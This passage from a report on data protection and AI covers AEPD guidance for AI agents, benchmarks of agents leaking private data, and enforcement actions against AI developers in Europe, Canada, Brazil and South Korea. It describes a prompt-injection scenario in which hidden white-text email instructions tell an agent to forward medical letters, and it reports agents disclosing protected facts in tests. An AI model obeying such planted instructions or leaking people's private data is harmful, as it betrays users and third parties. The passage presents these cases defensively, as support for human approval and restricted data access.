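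Checking any of this requires logs, because without them nobody could tell whether the agent had opened the friend's message. But a detailed log would contain another copy of that message, and it could show an employer everything its staff had asked an agent to do. The model is a particular concern because requests from many unrelated tasks pass through it. The AEPD therefore suggests that the model's own log should record the source and type of each request, but not its content. The organisation can keep fuller records separately for each purpose.

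Human approval is the last control before an agent sends data out. The AEPD recommends it for actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect, such as sending messages, making payments or deleting records. Users could also set their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. Approval also matters for consent. If the clinic's website asks Hanna to share her health data with a research partner, and an agent ticks the box to reach the next page, she has not meaningfully given explicit consent. The AEPD warns that agents might give consent or enter into contracts for a user, and wants organisations to prevent this unless they have some control over it.

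The AEPD borrows a "Rule of 2" from cybersecurity to show when such controls are indispensable. An agent should never combine all three of these properties without further safeguards:

- it processes material that outsiders can influence;
- it can reach sensitive information;
- it acts without a person's approval.

Hanna's agent has all three properties. Anyone can email her, her inbox contains medical letters, and the agent can submit forms by itself. An attacker could send her an email with a hidden instruction, such as one to forward the clinic's letters, in white text on a white background. Hanna would not see the text, but the agent would read it. Requiring her approval before the agent sends anything would remove the third property, provided she checked what she was approving.

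People often don't check what a system does, particularly when it is usually right. The AEPD wants human supervisors to have the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, independence from pressure, and enough information and time. It also warns organisations against blaming the supervisor for faults in the system's design. Approval is most useful when requests are rare, because a person who must confirm every click will soon stop reading. Narrow permissions are therefore a better first defence.

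### When an agent decides about somebody

Under Article 22, an organisation may make a wholly automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Decisions that use special category data require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

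Hanna's agent does not make this kind of decision when it picks Thursday over Tuesday. Suppose the clinic also has an agent that reads appointment requests and ranks them by urgency. It classes Hanna's check-up as routine and offers her a date in May, and no staff member reviews the ranking. According to the AEPD, a decision is significant if it could substantially affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged effect, or exclude or discriminate against them. A delay of several months in diabetes care could well qualify.

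The clinic would be the controller, and because it used health data, it would need explicit consent or a suitable law. It would also have to tell Hanna about the automated decision and explain the logic behind it. That could be difficult if the agent had divided the job into several small steps, none of which looked like a decision. If a receptionist approved the whole list without reading it, the decision would still be automated. Hanna might not realise there was anything to contest, particularly if her own agent had accepted the May date for her.

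Many harmful actions, such as emailing a medical letter to the wrong person, fall outside Article 22. The AEPD recommends assessing these risks separately and making actions reversible where possible, though an email is irreversible once someone has read it.

The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept tighter limits on significant decisions that use special category data. Those limits would cover the clinic's ranking. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* (2026) reported that the ICO planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions later in 2026.

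### Do agents use only the data they need?

Researchers usually test this by mixing irrelevant private facts with the information an agent needs. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) set agents 246 tasks on copies of a forum, an online shop and a site for software developers. In one task, an agent had to comment on a piece of code after reading a chat between colleagues, who had also mentioned that one of them would be away. If the agent's comment included the absence, it counted as a leak of private data.

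Leak rates ranged from 10% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Telling GPT-4o what counts as sensitive, with worked examples, reduced its leak rate from 36% to 9%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 46% to 42%. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also found that models seemed more careful when asked whether they should share a fact than when carrying out a task.

Developers have since replaced those models, but newer ones also leak. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave five models 389 tasks that used working email, calendar, messaging and other services filled with invented records. It counted a task as a leak if the agent's final action disclosed at least one protected fact.

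| Model | No protection | Told to respect privacy | Separate minimisation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 40.3% | 37.6% | 18.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 46.5% | 44.5% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 52.1% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% | 22.4% |
| Average | 46.8% | 43.0% | 19.7% |

For the results in the last column, a second model checked whether each fact the agent was about to send was necessary for the task. It could let the fact through, replace it with something vaguer or block it. This more than halved the leaks, and the agents remained about as helpful on average. Checking instead whether it was appropriate for this recipient to receive this fact about this person worked slightly better, with a leak rate of 17.8%.

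The scenarios deliberately include sensitive facts, so these rates do not predict how often an agent would leak in everyday use. Three AI models judged the results, and no person had checked their verdicts. The comparison between columns is more reliable than any single figure, and it suggests that a general instruction to respect privacy does very little to prevent leaks.

The check mainly prevents disclosure, but data minimisation also covers what an agent reads. The agents received 79.2% of the protected facts without protection and 75.5% with the minimisation check. Some of this is hard to avoid, because one email may contain both a necessary fact and a private one. But consulting data counts as processing under the GDPR, so a company could break the minimisation principle even if it sends nothing improper. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) similarly criticises tests that measure only what agents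 send, and offers a test of what they acquire in 16 kinds of application.

Limiting the data at the source addresses both problems. *AskWearables* (2026) tests a gate between an agent and a user's fitness tracker data. The gate releases only the computed answer that a task requires, much as a calendar might show only "free" or "busy". Agents given the raw data leaked in 55.0% of runs, for example by including private figures in a message to the user's manager. Agents given ordinary lookup tools leaked in 23.7% of runs, and agents using the gate leaked in one run out of 300, in which the model had invented the figure it disclosed.

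The gate made no measurable difference to leaks by the three most advanced models, each of which leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any condition. Better models may therefore avoid leaks in simpler cases without the gate. The test measured leaks of particular figures, such as weight and heart rate, which are probably easier to withhold than personal details scattered through an inbox.

Training can also reduce leaks. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a small open model trained on privacy judgments matched GPT-5.4 mini and leaked less than the other leading models in the comparison. It still leaked in 38.3% of cases on an older test, PrivacyLens. On present evidence, a company will struggle to show that it minimises data if it relies on its agent's discretion, and will have a much stronger case if it restricts what data the agent can access.

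### Private messages as training data

A company that runs an agent might also want to keep what the agent reads to train its next model. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports that several companies dropped plans of this kind after talks with the DPC. They had intended to extract data from private message services through people's use of agents or "other personalised intelligence tools".

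The DPC had been in talks for some weeks with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority. It told them that training on private communications was a serious intrusion on both users and non-users and did not comply with the GDPR. The companies that had planned such training then gave "clear commitments" not to do it. The DPC emphasised the position of people like Hanna's friend, who probably don't know that the person they are writing to uses an agent.

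Several companies have promised not to train on special category data, but the DPC rules out such training only if it is not "in full compliance with the GDPR". The talks are continuing.

The statement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the promises. It gives neither the names nor the number of the companies, and Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* could not identify them either. Telecompaper describes the pledge as covering training "in Europe", but the DPC's text mentions no territory. The DPC also does not say whether the commitments are in writing, how long they last or whether any company had already collected messages for training.

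The scope of the promise is also unclear. Suppose the agent summarises the friend's message for Hanna, and the company trains on Hanna's conversations with the agent. A sensible reading of the promise would exclude the summary from training too, since it contains the same private information, but the published wording does not settle this.

The commitments are probably less binding than an order. The DPC announced no formal decision or fine, only that it would work to ensure the companies kept their word and would take further action if necessary. If a company broke its promise, the DPC would presumably have to show that the training itself was unlawful, which the company could dispute in court. The companies still have a strong reason to comply, because their lead authority has already told them how it interprets the law. But users cannot tell whether the agent connected to their email belongs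 to one of these companies.

The statement covers only training, so it does not stop Hanna's agent from reading her friend's message during the booking or keeping a note about it. The DPC and other European authorities are still assessing such uses, and Woollacott reported that in September the DPC was already expecting more cases about agents. The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training, but this is little help to Hanna's friend if she has no account with the company.

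## What have European enforcement cases changed?

European authorities have obtained most of their concessions from AI developers through temporary bans, a court application and private talks. Fines have achieved less, and a court has annulled the best-known one.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports about the bug led Italy's Garante to open an investigation, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the Garante did not have to defer to a lead authority. On 30 March, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

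Twelve days later the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made certain changes. ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, 2026). According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks.

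The notice told people more about how OpenAI used their data but did not change that use. The opt-out achieved more because it let users keep their conversations out of future training. OpenAI also offered it to people in Europe who had never used ChatGPT, so Hanna could have objected to the use of her forum post if she had heard of the opt-out. OpenAI still offers the opt-out but trains on conversations by default, so the opt-out's effect depends on how many people find it. The age check mostly relied on users to give their real date of birth. OpenAI did not have to change the models it had already trained.

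The ban almost certainly caused these changes, since OpenAI made them within a few weeks to meet the Garante's conditions. The Cross-Border Data Forum also argues that pressure from European authorities contributed to OpenAI's decision to open a European office, and that OpenAI would not have opened one voluntarily. That is less certain, because a company with so many European users would probably have wanted an office there anyway. The Garante later lost its case because of the office.

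### The fine and the Court of Rome

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the Garante's findings. OpenAI had:

- not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data;
- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy;
- failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante;
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages;
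- not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The law firm WSGR, which represented OpenAI, says the campaign's subject was AI model training. The order could have mattered more than the fine, because a television advert would reach far more people like Hanna than a notice on OpenAI's website.

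OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it.

The case depended on when OpenAI gained an establishment in the EU. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. From then on, the DPC was OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent the DPC only its files on conduct it considered ongoing.

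The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the EDPB. Under that opinion, if a company acquires a main establishment in the EU while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante made its decision more than eight months too late to keep the case. The opinion also states that the issue arises "mainly" with continuing infringements, which the court took to mean that it can also arise with finished ones.

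The court also had a practical reason. If jurisdiction depended on whether an infringement had ended, someone would have to examine the infringement before knowing which authority could judge it. Several authorities might then claim parts of the same case.

A national authority can still act when a matter affects only its own country, when it needs to take urgent temporary measures, or when the lead authority declines the case. The court found that none of these exceptions applied. It did not examine OpenAI's other nine arguments, so it neither confirmed nor rejected the finding that OpenAI had trained its models without establishing a legal basis.

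PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no appeal. The July press summary of Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) does not mention one either, but it covers the previous year's work. The Garante may not have appealed, but these omissions do not prove it.

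### Can Ireland take over the case?

In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to deal with the allegations against OpenAI. In its view, the case file "merely changes hands".

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) doubt that the DPC's role as lead authority covers the infringements alleged at ChatGPT's launch, because that role comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not yet exist. The clearest example is the bug that OpenAI did not report. OpenAI had 72 hours to notify an authority after becoming aware of a breach. If it knew on the day the bug occurred, the deadline passed on 23 March 2023, one day before it set up the Irish company. If Italy has lost its power to punish this omission and Ireland never had that power, no authority can punish it.

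The EDPB's 2019 opinion supports ADVANT Nctm's view. It states that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, which would be pointless if that authority could not decide it. But the opinion is guidance, so it cannot give an authority a power that the GDPR withholds. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice (CJEU) may have to settle the question. The answer also matters outside Italy, because other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

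PPC Land describes the judgment as a "playbook" for companies outside Europe. A developer could launch without a European office, accept any temporary orders, and then open a genuine subsidiary in the country of its choice before any authority reached a final decision. An earlier PPC Land article (2026) pointed out that the Rome court did not find that OpenAI had planned this.

The tactic is limited because the subsidiary must carry out real activity and recognition can take time. OpenAI obtained the DPC's recognition nearly 11 months after setting up its Irish company, and a quicker authority could have finished its case in that time. The Garante did not notify OpenAI of formal proceedings until 26 January 2024, ten months after the ban and 20 days before the recognition. Opening an office also does not prevent a ban at launch, when the company has no lead authority. The judgment therefore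 makes it harder to punish a developer for past conduct, but has less effect on an authority's power to stop a new product.

### Meta's pause and LinkedIn's narrower plan

In June 2024, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It revised the plan while the DPC sought the EDPB's opinion on AI models, and went ahead in May 2025 after the Cologne court refused to stop it.

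The Cross-Border Data Forum lists Meta's revisions as clearer notices, easier ways to object, the removal of some identifying details from the data, and output filters. It concludes that Meta's final terms "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems overstated, because Meta still trained on adults' public posts unless they objected. The notices and forms gave people a better chance to keep their posts out, but only the removal of identifying details changed the data of people who did nothing.

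The pause kept these posts out of Meta's training for 11 months, but Meta's new plan also covered posts from before the pause, so people who did not object gained only a delay. The plan included the improved safeguards when training resumed, but their value depends on how many identifying details Meta's software misses, which outsiders cannot measure.

LinkedIn's case was similar but had no long interruption. The DPC reviewed LinkedIn's plan before training began in November 2025, so the company could make changes such as excluding users under 18 simply by leaving their data out.

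### X's undertaking and the later Grok cases

X trained its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts before Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had finished raising its concerns. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the training.

X soon agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed for training between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In September it made this undertaking permanent, and the case ended without a judgment. The DPC had obtained a lasting change to the training data within about a month. X made the change only after the DPC went to court, so the court action was clearly the cause.

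However, the undertaking covered only posts that X had processed over less than three months, and it did not settle whether X could train on others. Because there was no judgment, other developers also learned little about which part of the training had been unlawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into how X used public posts to train Grok. It opened another in February 2026, after people had used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a decision by December 2026.

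The DPC intervened again in November 2026 over X's agent, Grok Bot. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), X had used information about other people, gathered through the agent, to train AI models. The DPC asked X to stop, and X confirmed to POLITICO that it had suspended this use. Gerke writes in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that the restriction applies "vorerst" (for the time being).

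The companies in the DPC's statement of December 2026 promised to abandon plans to train on private messages. X had already trained on the material it agreed to stop using, and a suspension does not remove anything from a trained model. The DPC had to request this suspension barely two years after X's permanent undertaking. Even after the first case, X evidently did not consult the DPC before using a new source of personal data, or at least did not wait for its answer.

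### Companies with no European office

Italy has been freer to act against companies that have no establishment in the EU. In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and whether they used it for training. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante restricted their processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect.

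The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in place in March 2026 and DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. This is a lasting change to a product's release, and much more severe than OpenAI's four-week absence. But the ban did not require DeepSeek to train its models differently. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an Italian company can download a model and run it on its own servers. DeepSeek would then receive no data from that company's users, but any personal data in the model would remain.

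About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, according to Christakis and Monga. They say the Rome judgment could mean that if DeepSeek opened a recognised European office a month before one of these authorities was due to fine it, all of them would have to hand over their cases.

Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. The Garante blocked it in February 2023, mainly because of the risks to children, and suspended the block that June on conditions that included better information for users and age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. It found that, when the block began, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, even though it claimed to exclude minors. Luka had since introduced age checks, but the Garante found that they were still deficient two years after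 the block.

The Garante's fine against Luka mostly concerned the Replika service, and a better privacy policy or age check does not change what a model has learned. The Garante asked Luka separately about how it trained the model behind Replika.

In July 2026, four months after the Rome judgment, the Garante fined the American company behind another companion chatbot, Character.AI. The news agency Radiocor (2026) reported that the company had been late in completing its impact assessment and appointing an EU representative, and that its privacy notice, safeguards for minors and age checks had shortcomings. The company needed a representative because it had no EU establishment, which is also why the Garante could act alone.

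The Italian fine was €158,000, which is unlikely to influence a large developer, though it could deter a start-up. Character.AI had made its most important change for children months before the fine, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That change followed lawsuits by American families, so the fine had little to do with it.

### What should happen to a model trained unlawfully?

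None of these cases required a developer to withdraw a model because of how the model was trained. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB distinguishes three scenarios to explain how unlawful training should affect a model's later use.

- The developer keeps using a model that contains personal data. Suppose it trained on Hanna's post without a legal basis and now runs a chatbot on the result. An authority must decide in each case whether training and running the chatbot have separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the chatbot. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run it, the earlier breach counts against the developer in the balancing test.
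- Another company uses a model that contains personal data. The company that builds a health assistant on the developer's model should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The check should be more thorough if the assistant poses greater risks to people.
- Somebody makes the model anonymous before its further use. The unlawful training then does not affect the model's later operation, though the GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users type in.

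Under the last scenario, a developer could benefit from training first and dealing with the law afterwards, but very few general-purpose models could pass the EDPB's test for anonymity.

Formal decisions matter a great deal when one company builds on another's model. Most customers cannot inspect the developer's training data, so an official finding would be the most useful thing to check. Italy's Garante issued a finding about ChatGPT, but the Rome court annulled it for reasons unrelated to the training. A company that builds on OpenAI's models today has no decision from an EU authority to rely on, either for or against them.

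The EDPB explains that an authority can impose a fine, restrict the processing, and require the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. When partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining.

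No EU authority appears to have ordered a developer to delete a general-purpose model. Even when Italy's Garante decided that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training, it only fined the company and ordered it to run an information campaign. One likely reason is that an order to delete a model used by millions of people, over a breach affecting a small part of its training data, would be hard to defend in court as proportionate. The developer could also appeal on the ground that it is uncertain whether models contain personal data at all.

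An order to delete a model can also come too late. Developers replace their models every few months, while the Garante took 19 months to go from its ban to its fine. By then, deleting the model that first ran ChatGPT would have had little commercial effect. An order to erase the unlawful part of the training dataset would be more useful, because developers reuse their data and the order would also affect later models. It would have to cover copies and derived datasets, or the developer could train on another version of the same text.

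### Pressure without fines, or rules without decisions?

The Cross-Border Data Forum acknowledges that authorities have changed how AI companies operate without imposing final penalties. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in about four weeks, and X gave up a source of data in about a month. By contrast, the Garante's fine was no longer in place three years after the investigation began.

In each of these successes, the company wanted to launch a service, start training or avoid a court order, so a delay would have hurt it more than a concession. This pressure is much less effective once a model is finished and on the market. It also seems to require a credible threat. The DPC got its undertaking from X by going to court, and Meta could expect an order if it refused to pause.

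Private agreements also leave other developers and the public with little information. An authority can accept terms weaker than the law requires, and outsiders cannot easily tell. The Cologne court even treated the DPC's decision not to stop Meta as a sign that Meta's safeguards were adequate.

The Cross-Border Data Forum sees a growing gap between how much guidance authorities publish and how many decisions they make. In March 2026 it found no other final European decision on ChatGPT's launch period, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also started investigations in 2023. Whether OpenAI trained its early models lawfully is therefore still unresolved more than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

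The lead authority rule explains part of the delay. It has moved the OpenAI cases to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which also supervises Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. The DPC's inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 has already lasted longer than the model was in use. PPC Land reports that the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025 for refusing to investigate a complaint about Meta filed in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect.

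The lead-authority rule cannot fully explain why so few cases have been finished. OpenAI had no lead authority for more than ten months after Italy's ban, and any national authority could have finished a case in that time, but none did. The DeepSeek investigations have had no lead authority either, and their main result so far is a ban in one country, with no noticeable effect on users elsewhere in the EU. Without a lead authority, a developer could also face 30 regulators across the European Economic Area, who may disagree even on whether a model contains personal data.

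More fines would not necessarily make the rules clearer. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over its advertising, because the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, so the case still produced some guidance. PPC Land cites an estimate that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested. It also cites noyb's figure that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against major companies. Both figures include fines still under appeal, so they are better evidence of delay than of failure.

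On balance, regulatory pressure has worked well for data that a company has not yet used, when a change does the most good. It has done almost nothing about data already in a model. To address that data, an authority would have to decide that particular training was unlawful and order a remedy, and the decision would have to survive in court. A formal decision on X's or OpenAI's past training would also help developers that never have private talks with the DPC see which practices it considers unlawful and why.

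The table separates changes to what people are told or can choose from changes to the data, the model or its release.

| Case | Action and legal outcome | Notices and user controls | Data, model or release | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Ban in March 2023; €15 million fine in 2024, annulled in 2026 with no ruling on the merits | New notice, opt-out from training, age check | ChatGPT unavailable for four weeks; objections keep data out of future training | The opt-out did; existing models did not change |
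| Meta, Ireland | Pause agreed in June 2024; no formal decision against the training | Clearer notices, easier objections | Some identifying details removed; output filters | The pause ended in May 2025; the safeguards were in place when training began |
| X's public posts, Ireland | Court application in August 2024; undertaking without a judgment; inquiry since April 2025 | None in the undertaking | No further training on posts processed from May to August 2024 | Yes, but only for those posts |
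| X's Grok Bot, Ireland | Request from the DPC in November 2026 | None reported | Training on other people's information suspended | Too early to tell |
| LinkedIn, Ireland | Review before training in November 2025; no formal approval | Not the main change | Less data, no users under 18, filters for sensitive data | In place at the start of training; effectiveness unknown |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Restriction on processing since January 2025 | None known | App withdrawn from Italian stores | Ban still in force in March 2026; the models remain available to download |
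| Replika, Italy | Block in February 2023; €5 million fine in 2025 | Revised notice, age checks | No known change to the model | Partly; the age checks were still deficient in 2025 |
| Character.AI, Italy | €158,000 fine in July 2026 | No change clearly due to the fine | No change clearly due to the fine | Does not apply |

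## What have authorities outside Europe changed?

Four Canadian authorities have published findings on ChatGPT's training that still stand, which no European authority has yet done. Canadian laws are stricter than the GDPR on one point, because they require consent by default and have no general equivalent of legitimate interests.

### Canada's findings on ChatGPT

Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint. The authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later, and all four published their conclusions on 6 May 2026. OpenAI disputed their jurisdiction, partly because it had no office or staff in Canada before it released ChatGPT there. According to *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026), federal law requires only a "real and substantial connection"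 to Canada, which OpenAI had because it offered ChatGPT to Canadians and sold them subscriptions.

The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The authorities accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected too much data for it. More than 99% of the pretraining data came from the public web, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The sources included social media and discussion forums, where people mention their health, their politics and their children. OpenAI had left out pornographic sites, the dark web and duplicates, but the authorities considered these exclusions far too limited.

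Canadian law allows some "publicly available" information to be used without consent, but regulations define that term to cover much less than a crawler can reach. OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan authorities rejected this because sensitive data and unexpected uses generally require express consent. Hanna's forum post would require it for both reasons. The three authorities also found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent from ChatGPT's users before training on their conversations. Quebec's authority added that OpenAI should have excluded those conversations from training by default.

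OpenAI gave people access to training data only if it could verify that the data related uniquely to them. Otherwise it told them only whether their name appeared in the training data. That would not tell Hanna, who posted as "rosebed71", whether the data included her posts.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change is a filter that detects and masks personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in web pages and licensed data before pretraining. OpenAI says it has used the filter for the models that now power ChatGPT. Like the filters the EDPB recommends, it would probably miss Hanna's diabetes. The overview gives no figure for how much personal information the filter misses.

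OpenAI introduced the filter during the investigation, so Canadian pressure may well have contributed. But European authorities were investigating OpenAI in the same years, and a company facing lawsuits over memorised text has other reasons to mask data. The Canadian authorities can more clearly take credit for a set of dated commitments:

| Deadline | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | A blog post in English and French about its privacy practices, which it would promote in Canadian media |
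| 6 August 2026 | A plainer account of its training sources, and a warning to people who use ChatGPT without logging in that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them |
| 6 November 2026 | More readable data exports, a report on the controls that keep retired datasets out of training, and a test of whether models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives |

OpenAI must also send the authorities evidence every quarter until it has met all of these commitments. Most of them concern notices or access, and none changes what a model learns from the web.

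The four authorities disagreed on whether this was enough. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, declared the case "conditionally resolved". British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their laws are more specific and OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for scraped data. Quebec's authority also considers the consent problem unresolved and may still issue orders.

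Read literally, the finding in British Columbia and Alberta means that nobody can lawfully offer a model trained on scraped personal data there. Both authorities can issue orders, but neither ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. They chose instead to monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises, so ChatGPT stayed on the market despite the finding.

The federal commissioner's more lenient conclusion also has a weakness. It relies partly on the argument that people can now expect developers to use their data because the public has become more aware of AI since ChatGPT's launch. This rewards developers for scraping data before people expected it, since their products made the practice familiar. Public awareness in 2026 also doesn't change what Hanna expected when she wrote her post in 2011.

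In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner also found that sexualised deepfakes made with X's chatbot Grok had broken federal privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

### Brazil's two-month suspension of Meta's training

Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR and recognises legitimate interests. In June 2024, Meta changed its privacy policy so that it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the Brazilian authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* puts the penalty for disobeying at 50,000 reais a day, or about $9,000.

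The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* sets out the ANPD's reasons. Public posts and photos can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not allow companies to process such data on the basis of legitimate interests. People had posted mainly for friends and family, often long before Meta changed its policy. Meta had not explained how the training served the best interests of children, as Brazilian law requires. The ANPD also noted that Meta had told its EU users about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians could learn of it only from the privacy policy and had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

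Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July, because Meta had promised safeguards without giving dates or showing that they were in place. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta had agreed to:

- notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training;
- offer a simpler objection form, including for people without an account;
- replace identifying details with codes or similar substitutes during pretraining;
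- leave out the data of anyone under 18.

The suspension clearly caused these changes, and the last two affect the training data. The daily fine can hardly have been the reason Meta agreed, since defying the order for the whole two months would have cost only about half a million dollars. Meta probably cared more about resuming its plans in one of its biggest markets. It had also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that July, including a WhatsApp sticker maker, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

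The ANPD left the harder questions, including whether legitimate interests could support the training at all, for a full inspection. The Future of Privacy Forum found it unclear whether Meta had used Brazilians' posts before the order, and what would happen to those posts if it had. Other developers have also had to wait for general rules. The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) lists guidance on web scraping as overdue and sets a new target of the first half of 2026.

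### South Korea's terms for DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) questioned DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek cooperated more than it had in Italy, admitting shortcomings and promising to work with the PIPC. According to The Korea Times (2025), the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service until it had fixed the shortcomings, and DeepSeek agreed. The suspension stopped new downloads of the app.

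South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to Volcano, a company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance, without telling the users or asking for their consent. DeepSeek said it had blocked these transfers from 10 April, The Express Tribune reported. Later that month the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted, appoint a representative in Korea and improve its security. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that these recommendations would have the force of a correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days.

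Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and added an opt-out that let users delete their prompts and keep them out of training, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC had not yet verified that the prompts sent to Volcano had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

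Within three months, Korean users got a real choice about their future conversations. The terms did not require DeepSeek to change the model or the scraped data used to train it, so they do not help Koreans who appear on web pages but have never used the app.

### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has several times made companies delete models as well as data. The United States has no general national privacy law, so the FTC relies on its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices and on a law about children's data. South Korea's PIPC has since used the same remedy, in a case that privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min described for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

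| Case | What the authority objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, US, 2021 | A photo storage app kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts and used customers' faces to develop facial recognition | The photos, the face data and the facial recognition models built with them |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), US, 2022 | A weight-loss app for children collected their data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms built with them |
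| Rite Aid, US, 2023 | A pharmacy chain's facial recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images and any algorithms built with them |
| Alipay, South Korea, 2025 | Kakao Pay sent Alipay 40 million users' data without their consent | A model that scored those users for Apple's payment service |

None of these models was general-purpose. Each did one narrow job with data from a known group of customers, so the authority could easily show which data had gone into which model. The company could also delete the model without affecting anyone who had built on it. A frontier model is trained on data from millions of websites, and the FTC would first have to show that collecting public posts was unfair or deceptive. All three American cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide how far the remedy extends.

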